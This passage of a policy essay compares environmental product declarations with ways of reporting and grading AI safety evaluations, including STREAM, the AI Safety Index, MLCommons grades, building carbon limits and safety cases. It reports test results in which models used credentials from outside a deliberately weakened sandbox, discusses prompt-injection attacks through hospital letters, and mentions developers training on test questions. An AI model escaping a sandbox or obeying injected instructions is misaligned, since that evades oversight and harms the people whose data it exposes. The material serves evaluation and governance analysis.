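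The validity period of an environmental declaration is poorly suited to frontier models. Albomay's declaration is valid for five years, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and refer to a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A model's declaration would therefore have to name the exact version tested, and an expiry triggered by changes to the model or its safeguards would make more sense than a fixed date.

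EPD International's rule that a manufacturer must update its EPD when an indicator gets 10% worse would also need revision. A rise in failure rate from 3.0% to 3.3% is a 10% increase, but on a test with 1,000 tasks it means three more failures, which could easily be chance.

### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

Partial evaluation rules already exist for one subject, chemical and biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about benchmarks in this area and includes a three-page template. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It covers how to report a test, but not which tests to run or how to run them. A developer could therefore meet every criterion with a badly designed test, though readers could then see that it was bad.

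STREAM has six groups of criteria, most of which have a counterpart in an EPD.

| Group in STREAM | What the developer should report | Closest part of an EPD |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, results that would rule it in or out, a sample question | Description of the indicator |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers | Functional unit and calculation rules |
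| Elicitation (how the tester got the best out of the model) | Exact version, active safeguards, methods used | System boundary |
| Performance | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Data quality |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts, or another point of comparison | None |
| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, disagreements about it | None, since an EPD may not contain judgements |

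In October 2025 Reed and colleagues used the STREAM criteria to assess three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM lists 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as grading by a person or by a model, which leaves 23 to count. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met by at least one. None of the reports met the other seven.

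These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and each report on its own contained much less. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. On the virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve quickly by copying each other. A programme operator could bring about the same improvement by making the fields compulsory.

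The seven unmet criteria are a harder problem. No report contained a sample question or a full account of elicitation, perhaps because the developers feared helping attackers or competitors. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The reports also didn't specify what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic gave a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the benchmarks into a decision. This gap seems to have persisted after the study, since Mowshowitz was still asking for this information about biological weapons in November 2026.

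The comparison is limited as evidence. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and they admit that others could apply its criteria differently, although they sent their assessments to the companies and considered the companies' objections. The reports came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether developers will follow it. They also aren't typical, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot. Other companies had published less, or nothing, about their leading models.

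Unlike an EPD, STREAM also asks for the developer's conclusion about how dangerous the model is and how that conclusion is linked to the evidence. These requirements form its last group of criteria, which an EPD programme would exclude. McCaslin and colleagues consider it essential for the public to see how test results inform decisions. A developer could satisfy both STREAM and EPD rules by using the first five groups for the declaration and publishing its conclusions separately, much as a manufacturer keeps advertising out of its EPD.

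### Other templates

The idea of adapting product paperwork to AI goes back at least to 2019, when Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets. They modelled these on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its own product meets a standard. Such a declaration is closer to a verdict than an EPD is. FactSheets also suit general-purpose models poorly, as Dhar and colleagues explain, because each one describes a finished AI service, which may combine several models. A developer can't fill in the fields for customers' workflows and service monitoring when thousands of customers will use its model in different ways.

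Two other templates, Eval Factsheets and BenchmarkCards, document an evaluation rather than the model being evaluated. A declaration could save space by linking to completed versions of these instead of describing each test.

The AAIMES Network's advice overlaps with much of STREAM, but it consists of general principles and applies to evaluations of every kind. According to the network, testers should at least state the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties and any conflict of interest. The network considers its advice consistent with NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and points to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also warns that a format that is too rigid could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. This is a serious concern for an EPD for AI, because buyers can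 compare EPDs only if the format is rigid.

A proposal from August 2026 comes closer to an EPD in form. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue that AI governance needs technical standards like ISO's as well as laws. They want each AI system to carry a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file in a standard format, with figures on bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. Developers would measure energy use on a specified task with specified hardware, which amounts to a functional unit. If a developer trained a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's manifest would link to the large one's, much as the bottler's EPD draws on the cap maker's.

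The content is less useful here, because the three core subjects do not include dangerous capabilities or deception. The rules on bias are also looser than an EPD's. A developer must report one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups but may choose which measures to use, so two developers could both comply and publish figures that can't be compared. To get companies to take part, Wasi and colleagues look to government purchasing. They cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a common requirement through a US executive order and later purchasing rules, without a treaty.

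### A declaration for one test

Anthropic's sandbox test suits a draft declaration because it produces one simple figure. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its models exploited the weakness. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. The primary source is section 6.5.1 of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which covers sandbox escapes.

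EPD International bans comparisons, so only the 3.1% belongs in the declaration for Mythos 5.2. The other two models would have their own declarations. In the draft below, "to be supplied" marks a field that these percentages don't fill and that Anthropic would have to complete from its system card or records. It does not mean that Anthropic has kept the information secret. The number of scenarios is assumed so that the margin of error can be calculated.

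| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2, released 9 November 2026. Exact version tested: to be supplied |
| Evaluation rules | None exist yet for this kind of test |
| Task set | Scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox |
| Effort budget | To be supplied |
| System boundary | Tools, standing instructions and active safeguards: to be supplied |
| Indicator | Share of scenarios in which the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
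| Result | 3.1% |
| Number of scenarios | 1,000 (assumed) |
| Attempts per scenario | 1 (assumed) |
| 95% margin of error | 1.1 percentage points either way, given these assumptions |
| Grading | Who or what decided whether a scenario counted, and how many decisions a person checked: to be supplied |
| Additional information | Signs of test recognition in this test: to be supplied |
| Withheld for security | How models got past the sandbox |
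| Verifier | To be supplied. METR's review concerned AI research ability |
| Valid for | The version tested, with the same safeguards |
| Comparability | Compare only with results from the same scenarios, budget and boundary |

The usual formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of scenarios. With p = 0.031 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points, so the plausible range is 2.0% to 4.2% for Mythos 5.2. For Opus 5.5 it is 2.2% to 4.4%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so a buyer should treat the two models as equal on this test. If the true rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, a test would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish that gap from chance. Mythos 5, at 39% with a margin of 3 points, is clearly different from both.

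These conclusions don't depend much on the assumed 1,000 scenarios. If both newer models ran the same number of scenarios once each, that number must have been at least 359, because no smaller number can produce both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359 scenarios, the margin for Mythos 5.2 would be 1.8 points. The scenarios may also resemble each other, which could matter more. If the 1,000 scenarios were 50 situations with 20 small variations each, and the model behaved the same way in all 20 variations of a situation, the test would contain only 50 independent trials and the margin would grow to almost 5 points. Mythos 5 would still be far apart from its successors.

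The fields marked "to be supplied" matter more than the margin. If Mythos 5 was tested with different tools or a larger budget, part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could be due to the test rather than the model. Its own declaration would settle this if the rules made those fields compulsory. The indicator is also fairly coarse. It counts a model that opens a stray file the same as one that uses somebody's password, so a committee might well split it in two.

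The draft leaves out Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment is "low", which Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with, so readers have to decide for themselves what to make of 31 incidents in 1,000 scenarios. This is difficult because the sandbox was weakened, and the figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would do the same in ordinary use. Anthropic's rating also covers far more than the sandbox test, so checking it would require declarations for the other tests and some way of combining them.

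## The case for an overall score or grade

The draft declaration for Anthropic's sandbox test has 17 fields. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks for a single model, and declarations of that length for all of them would contain about 3,600 entries. No purchasing officer comparing three models will read that many entries for each. Supporters of an overall score argue that most readers will look at only one thing, so someone competent should choose it.

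MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gives chatbots grades from Poor to Excellent. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons calls such grades "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". The policy interviewees who tried Evaluation Cards wanted something similar.

A grade is also easy to report and remember. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The report runs to more than 100 pages, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) conveyed the top results in one sentence: a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had likened the previous edition to an unflattering report card. The institute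 is counting on this kind of coverage. In its two-page summary, it says it wants to make companies' practices comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

Leaving out an overall score also doesn't stop people from summarizing the results. If a developer publishes 212 figures, a journalist or salesperson will pick one to stand for the rest. That choice gives one test a weight of 100% and every other test a weight of zero, and nobody has to publish or defend the weighting. EconoTimes' headline on GPT-6.2 was about the risk tier OpenAI had assigned to its own model, so the most visible verdict came from the company selling it.

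Sellers who choose which figures to publish will tend to favour capability over safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual survey of developers' openness, found that 12 of 13 companies had published capability evaluations of their flagship models. Only four had evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue.

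Buyers also apply weights, for example when they choose between a window with a lower climate impact and one that needs less water. BuildingGreen, a publisher for the green building trade, points out that people often set such priorities implicitly and that weighting factors help communicate them. It also warns that producing a single number requires many assumptions and simplifications. But readers can at least inspect a published weight and object to it.

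### From 16 figures to one

The European Union's Product Environmental Footprint (PEF) is similar in scope to an EPD but can produce a single number. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/2279* (2021) sets out the method but doesn't require anyone to use it.

SimaPro (2026), the manual for a life cycle assessment program, lists the steps that lead to a single score. The first step, characterisation, converts everything that contributes to one environmental problem into a common unit, such as kilograms of CO2-equivalent. An EPD includes only this step. The later steps are optional under ISO rules, and the PEF uses three of them.

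The assessor first divides the product's figure for each indicator by a reference amount, which is one person's yearly share of the world total. This step, called normalisation, turns kilograms and megajoules into fractions without units. The assessor then multiplies each fraction by a published weight and adds up the results to get the score.

For example, anyone can apply these steps to the figures in the EPD for Albomay's aluminium ingot. The reference amounts and weights below come from *Environmental impact categories*, an online table of the EU's factors.

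| Indicator | 1 kg of ingot | Reference amount | Ingot's fraction, in millionths | Weight | Contribution, in millionths of a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate impact | 0.98 kg CO2-equivalent | 8,100 kg | 121 | 21.06% | 25 |
| Fossil resources | 13.2 MJ | 65,000 MJ | 203 | 8.32% | 17 |
| Acidification | 0.00175 mol hydrogen-ion equivalent | 55.6 mol | 31 | 6.20% | 2 |
| Sum of the three | | | | | 44 |

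This is only part of a PEF score, because the full method has 16 impact categories. The energy figure is also a stand-in, since Albomay reports non-renewable energy as a whole. Still, the table shows how much the weights matter. The ingot's energy use looks like a bigger problem than its climate impact before weighting, but climate accounts for more than half of the weighted sum. A reader who thinks 21.06% is too much weight for climate can substitute another number and recalculate the sum.

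Other large weights include 8.96% for fine particles in the air, 8.51% for water use and 7.94% for land use. The weighting method goes back to JRC (2018), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each weight combines how much an impact matters with how reliably assessors can measure it. A Commission technical document gives climate change a robustness factor of 0.87 and toxicity one of 0.17. Their final weights were 21% and about 2%, so toxicity counts for little partly because the data are poor. The Commission has seen a need to review the weights.

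A score also depends on which indicators go into it. EEB (2026), a position paper from a federation of European environmental groups, argues that the 16 categories cover biodiversity loss and microplastics poorly or not at all. The PEF lets a company report such matters as additional information, but they don't affect the score, so someone who reads only the score will miss them.

Following a 2021 climate law, the French government developed a single score for the "environmental cost" of a garment, expressed in points, with more points for a greater impact. It adapted the PEF and added some of what the European method lacked, including microfibre shedding and a durability factor that counts against fast fashion. The scheme started in October 2025 and is voluntary for brands, but from October 2026 the decree allows third parties to calculate and publish a score for a garment if its brand has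 not done so. An AI scheme could adopt the same rule so that developers can't avoid a bad grade by publishing nothing.

### A grade for a model's behaviour

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, measures how well a chatbot resists requests for harmful answers. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced version 1.0, describes 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons of mass harm, self-harm, breaches of privacy and unqualified advice on health or law. Testers send the chatbot many prompts, and a group of other AI models checks whether each answer violates the benchmark's standard. MLCommons then calculates the percentage of violating answers, overall and for each hazard.

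MLCommons turns this percentage into a grade by comparing it with the result for a "reference model". According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference model combines the results of two real models, the best performers on the benchmark among those that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MLCommons publishes the rule for each grade. The right-hand column applies each rule to an invented case in which the reference model gives violating answers 2% of the time.

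| Grade | Rule | If the reference model violates in 2% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many violating answers as the reference | More than 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | More than 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | Less than 1% |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% violating answers, whatever the reference does | Less than 0.1% |

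In the first results, from December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned a grade of Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o earned Good, and OLMo, an open research model, earned Poor. Companies have since replaced these models several times.

With the reference model, readers can judge whether a figure is good compared with what else is on the market, which they couldn't do from Albomay's declaration. But they still can't judge whether the market is safe. MLCommons explains that a grade of Good means a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, so if the small open models improved and the reference fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that violates in 1.6% of answers would drop from Good to Fair without having changed.

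The grades are also coarse. In the invented case, two chatbots could both be graded Good even if one gave violating answers three times as often as the other. A grade also covers only what the test covers. AIwire reports that version 1.0 used single prompts with single answers, which may miss problems that emerge in a long conversation. The 12 hazards do not include prompt injection, so the hospital that lets a model read incoming letters would learn little about its main worry from a grade of Very Good.

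MLCommons' messaging rules require anyone who quotes a top-level grade to also give the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result. A buyer can then at least see how old a grade is.

### Grades for a company's conduct

AILuminate grades a model's behavior, but several better-known scores grade the company that made the model and can easily mislead someone choosing a model.

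The AI Safety Index covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute collects evidence on each company from public documents, press reports and a survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their field. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

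The table shows the results of the July 2026 edition. The last column is a recalculation, with each score rounded to the nearest letter on the institute's scale.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
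| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The published letter grades are consistent with always rounding down, so that a company would need the full 2.7 for a B-. With rounding to the nearest grade, only one company would have failed instead of three, and OpenAI would have kept its C+ from the previous edition. (The report does give OpenAI a C+ in one place.) Rounding down is a reasonable convention, but the finding that three companies failed, which is the kind of result that makes the news, depends on it.

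The weights are also partly hidden. Each domain counts for one sixth, which is public and open to dispute, but the experts' weights within a domain are unwritten, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. So the index replaces the salesperson's hidden weighting with that of seven named experts. That is surely an improvement, but the PEF publishes its weights, so it is a better example of what supporters promise.

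eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Only four of the 37 indicators are results on safety benchmarks. The others concern matters such as whether the company protects whistleblowers, supports outside research or sells to the military. Alibaba shows why this matters. The experts found its benchmark performance stronger than expected and gave it a C- for current harms, but an F for risk assessment helped to pull its overall grade down to D-. A hospital that only wants a well-behaved model could draw the wrong conclusion from the D-. A government deciding how closely to supervise Alibaba would have more use for it.

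The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, because it scores only how much a company discloses. Wan and colleagues check 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses its terms of use or the energy it used in training. A company gets one point for each indicator it discloses well enough, and its score is the total. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions before discussing the rest. In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

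Giving every disclosure equal points is also a way of weighting them. Disclosing how much water a training run used earns as much as disclosing how far the training data overlap with the test questions, although a reader of evaluation results needs the second much more. A high total also doesn't mean that the model is safe, because a company would get the same point for honestly publishing a dreadful risk evaluation as for publishing a reassuring one.

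A third project scores safety frameworks, the documents in which many AI developers set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic came first with 34%, the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%). OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

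These scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard. They calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. For each of the 780 scores, they publish the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can see exactly where it lost points. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this, and readers can check G42's result against the published reasoning.

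Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at explicit commitments in the frameworks, where Meta was more specific, while other ratings also count research and model documentation. Both rankings can be right, but a reader who sees only one ranking will get a different impression depending on which it is, and the label "safety score" is not enough to distinguish them.

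### Do grades put pressure on companies?

The Transparency Index offers the best evidence that overall scores can lead companies to disclose more. In its 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025 Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional score and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Some of this increase came from companies correcting the scorers' mistakes or pointing to documents the scorers had missed, but some companies disclosed new information, such as how they protect their models from theft.

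The same index shows the limits of this pressure. The five large American developers in an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking will raise the scores of the lowest-ranked companies and do much less for the rest. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and may score well simply because those customers ask more questions than consumers do.

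The average fell back to about 41 in 2025. The fall can't all be attributed to growing secrecy, because the team had rewritten the test and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. Some companies did become less open on particular points. For example, AI21 Labs, despite its much higher total, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it had used in training.

Participation also dropped. Fourteen companies wrote reports for the index in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the team contacted agreed to in 2025. This gives some support to the idea that companies will disclose more if nobody grades them. However, the companies that declined gave other reasons, such as being too busy, and the new questions were more demanding. Wan and colleagues still scored six of the companies that hadn't written reports, using public documents. Similarly, xAI failed to return its survey for the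 AI Safety Index for the first time in 2026, and five of the nine companies answered.

The safety grades have a weaker record. The Future of Life Institute has published them since 2024, and by July 2026 it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but new laws in Europe and the United States were pushing companies the same way. The institute can't show what the companies would have done without the grades, and they might have retreated further. A bad grade seems able to embarrass a company into publishing a document, but not into slowing down while it races its competitors.

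### Working to the grade

Critics object that a company will do whatever raises its grade, which may not be what makes its models safer. The organisations that give the grades sometimes tell companies how to raise them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lists ways on its website for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Most of the advice, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, is worth following even if a company does so only for the grade.

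Scoring companies on their documents becomes a problem when a document is easier to produce than the practice it describes. The institute finds the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a short report on the model, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave points for useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation", but Wan and colleagues have since tightened that rule.

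Publishing the figures separately wouldn't stop this. A developer that wants a good result on one test can train its model on the questions, and readers would struggle to notice. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An easier version of the virology benchmark was enough to make a figure uninformative, even though no grade was involved. As long as buyers care about a number, the developer has a reason to improve it by whatever means are easiest.

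The defences against gaming are much the same for overall scores and separate figures. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that MLCommons keeps both its test questions and the AI models that judge the answers secret from the models it grades. This makes it harder to train for the test, and it would work equally well for a percentage in a declaration. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies game overall scores more than separate figures.

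Unlike separate figures, an overall score does let a company make up for a bad result that is hard to fix with a good one that is easier to achieve. In the AI Safety Index, raising the grade for information sharing from C to B adds a sixth of a point to the overall score, which cancels a fall from C to D in existential safety. A company could therefore take greater risks with its most powerful models and keep its overall grade by publishing more documents.

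Publishing the component scores next to the overall score makes such a trade visible. The institute prints all six domain grades under the overall one, and MLCommons gives a grade for each hazard. This answers much of the complaint that a score hides information, but only for readers who look past the overall score, and the case for having one began with the observation that most readers won't.

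## The case for a judgement of acceptability: limits and safety cases

A purchasing officer who picks the safest of three models protects her own hospital. But the other two stay on the market, and if one of them gives good advice on growing a pathogen, figures and grades won't protect the people in danger, because they aren't the ones choosing a model. Supporters of the third position therefore want someone to decide whether each model is acceptable at all. Ranking the models can't settle that, since all three could be dangerous or all three harmless.

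The harm an AI model does to third parties is an externality, as is the CO2 from making a product. Buyers' choices do more to reduce CO2, because every builder who picks lower-carbon steel lowers total emissions a little, whatever other builders do. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If nine developers out of ten train their models to refuse, he will use the tenth, and a public table of refusal rates would help him find it.

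### Limits on top of declarations

Even for emissions, some governments have decided that informed buyers aren't enough and have set limits on figures of the kind that EPDs report.

California's Buy Clean California Act of 2017 caps the climate impact of structural steel, concrete reinforcing steel (rebar), flat glass and insulation in public works projects. According to the California Department of General Services' *Buy Clean California Act*, a guide for suppliers and state agencies, the manufacturer needs a verified EPD for the specific factory, and it must still be valid when the builders install the material. The limit covers only climate impact up to the point where the material leaves the factory, so it does not restrict, for example, how much water is used to make a steel beam.

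The law puts each limit at the industry average. Few factories had their own EPDs when the California Department of General Services set the first limits in 2022, so it took the averages from trade associations' industry-wide EPDs. The department reviews the limits every three years and may lower but not raise them. For the first review, its *Buy Clean California Act global warming potential adjustment study* (2025) also counted how many factories with suitable EPDs would pass. The limits below are in kilograms of CO2-equivalent per metric ton or, for mineral wool, per square metre at a standard insulation value.

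| Material | Limit from 2022 | Limit from 2025 | Surveyed factories that meet the 2025 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled steel sections | 1,010 | 1,010 | 13 of 14 |
| Hollow steel sections | 1,710 | 1,710 | 15 of 23 |
| Steel plate | 1,490 | 1,490 | 7 of 14 |
| Rebar | 890 | 755 | 18 of 27 |
| Flat glass | 1,430 | 1,430 | 4 of 5 |
| Light mineral wool board | 3.33 | 2.68 | 4 of 6 |
| Heavy mineral wool board | 8.16 | 6.82 | 0 of 1 |

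The first rebar limit excluded none of the 27 factories, while the new one excludes nine. For heavy mineral wool, the department found only one factory with a suitable EPD, at 8.02 kilograms, and then adopted a limit the factory can't meet.

These results depend on which average the department used. If it had averaged the factories' own figures, the rebar limit would have been 689 kilograms and only 13 factories would have passed. The same method would have given steel plate an average of 1,791, which was above the old limit, so the department couldn't have adopted it. The department kept the associations' averages because it wanted one method for all materials.

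The study does not estimate how much the law has cut emissions. The limits can hardly have caused the drop in the rebar average, because the trade association published the lower figure in September 2022, less than three months after the state began applying them to new contracts.

Denmark limits the climate impact of a building as a whole, so an architect can make up for a carbon-heavy façade with a lower-carbon roof. Since January 2023, the builders of most new buildings have had to calculate the climate impact over 50 years. Buildings of more than 1,000 square metres also had to stay below 12 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per square metre per year. In July 2025, stricter limits replaced this one and extended to smaller buildings. *Bygningsejerens rolle i forhold til klimakravene i bygningsreglementet*, a guide from the Danish housing authority, Social- og Boligstyrelsen, lists limits of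 6.7 kilograms for a detached house, 7.5 for flats and offices, and 8.0 for schools. The authority warns that a finished building over its limit often can't be brought under it, since any alteration uses more material.

Researchers can derive such limits from real buildings, as Tozan, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) did in *A novel approach to establishing bottom-up LCA-based limit values for new construction*. They collected data on 291 building projects, removed the experimental and highly specialised ones, and kept 163 that represented normal practice. They calculated each building's emissions, gave more weight to the types that Denmark builds most, and ranked the results from lowest to highest. A government can then set the limit according to the share of new buildings it wants to improve. If it wants half of them to improve, the limit is the median, 9.0 kilograms.

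Someone still has to decide how strict the limit should be. The original limit of 12 kilograms forced only 10% of new buildings to improve. *Greenhouse gas emissions of new buildings* (2023), an analysis that the housing authority commissioned from Aalborg University, proposed values for 2025 that would affect one third. In the Danish government's *Tillægsaftale om national strategi for bæredygtigt byggeri* (2024), the governing parties and five others agreed on a much stricter average of 7.1 kilograms, which requires about 85% of the buildings covered to do better than in 2021. They expected this to avoid 0.5 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 and cost building owners about 913 million kroner. Both figures are forecasts, and the parties had to judge whether the avoided emissions were worth the cost. They exempted hospitals, prisons and waterworks from the limit, but builders must still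 document those buildings' emissions.

The Reduction Roadmap proposed a stricter limit of 5.8 kilograms for 2025, based on the Paris climate agreement instead of current buildings. France's limits for 2022 to 2024 range from 640 to 900 kilograms per square metre, depending on the type of building, according to Tozan and colleagues. Denmark's limit of 12 kilograms a year comes to 600 over 50 years, but the two countries count different stages of a building's life.

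The European Union's revised Construction Products Regulation (2024) provides for declarations, grades and limits. Manufacturers will have to declare 19 environmental indicators. According to FPS Economy, Belgium's economics ministry, the requirement covers four climate indicators from January 2026, nine more from 2030 and the last six from 2032. The European Commission may add performance classes, which work like grades on a single indicator, and "threshold levels" that a product has to meet. It will also set minimum environmental requirements for public purchasing, according to the European Parliament's *New Regulation on Construction Products*.

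It is too early to measure any effect. The regulation has applied since 8 January 2026, but *Construction Products Regulation 2024* (2026), from the Irish construction industry body CIF, describes a gradual transition under a working plan that runs to 2029. The duty to declare starts for a product only after the Commission has published technical specifications for it, and the Commission had published none by August 2025.

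### Limits that developers set for themselves

Frontier AI developers already publish capability thresholds, which resemble limits. Each threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra precautions, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 or OpenAI's High and Critical. A developer may still release a model that crosses one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after placing it at CB-1, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 after placing it at Critical for cybersecurity. California's rebar limit is stricter in this respect, since rebar from a factory that exceeds 755 kilograms fails however carefully the builder uses it.

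Stelling and colleagues, who scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, describe how thresholds should work in principle. A company first states the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It then works out which test result would indicate that level of risk, say 50% on a virology test. It also decides how well its safeguards must perform from that point on, say by blocking 99.9% of dangerous requests, and pauses if they fall short.

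These numbers are invented, and the real frameworks contain few that could replace them. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company that never states its tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards. But outsiders can't see that tolerance, so they can't dispute it or notice when it changes.

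Most of the companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it isn't clear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards will loosen if everyone's models become more dangerous. California can only tighten its limits, whereas an AI company can tighten or loosen its framework. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

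The same company thus sets the threshold and announces whether its model has crossed it. It is as if Albomay set the limit on CO2 per ingot and then certified that its own ingots met it. Companies often have little independent checking internally either. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. In the developers' defence, they know their models better than anyone, and governments had not given them capability thresholds to use instead.

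### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a judgement. Stelling and colleagues define it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk". Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

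Suppose the hospital lets a model read its incoming letters, and hidden instructions succeed in 2% of test attacks. If the model can only sort letters into piles, a successful attack puts a letter in the wrong pile, and the safety case could be short. If the model can also open patient records and send e-mails, a successful attack could leak someone's medical history. The hospital would then need to show that something else, such as a person who checks outgoing messages, would catch the leak. The declaration contains the same 2% in both cases. Advocates of safety cases think a table of results can't replace the argument, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on facts about the use that a test of the model doesn't measure.

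A test also covers only the attacks the testers thought of. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that these are the attacks that matter, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

For frontier models, the developer usually makes one of three arguments. It claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm (an alignment argument).

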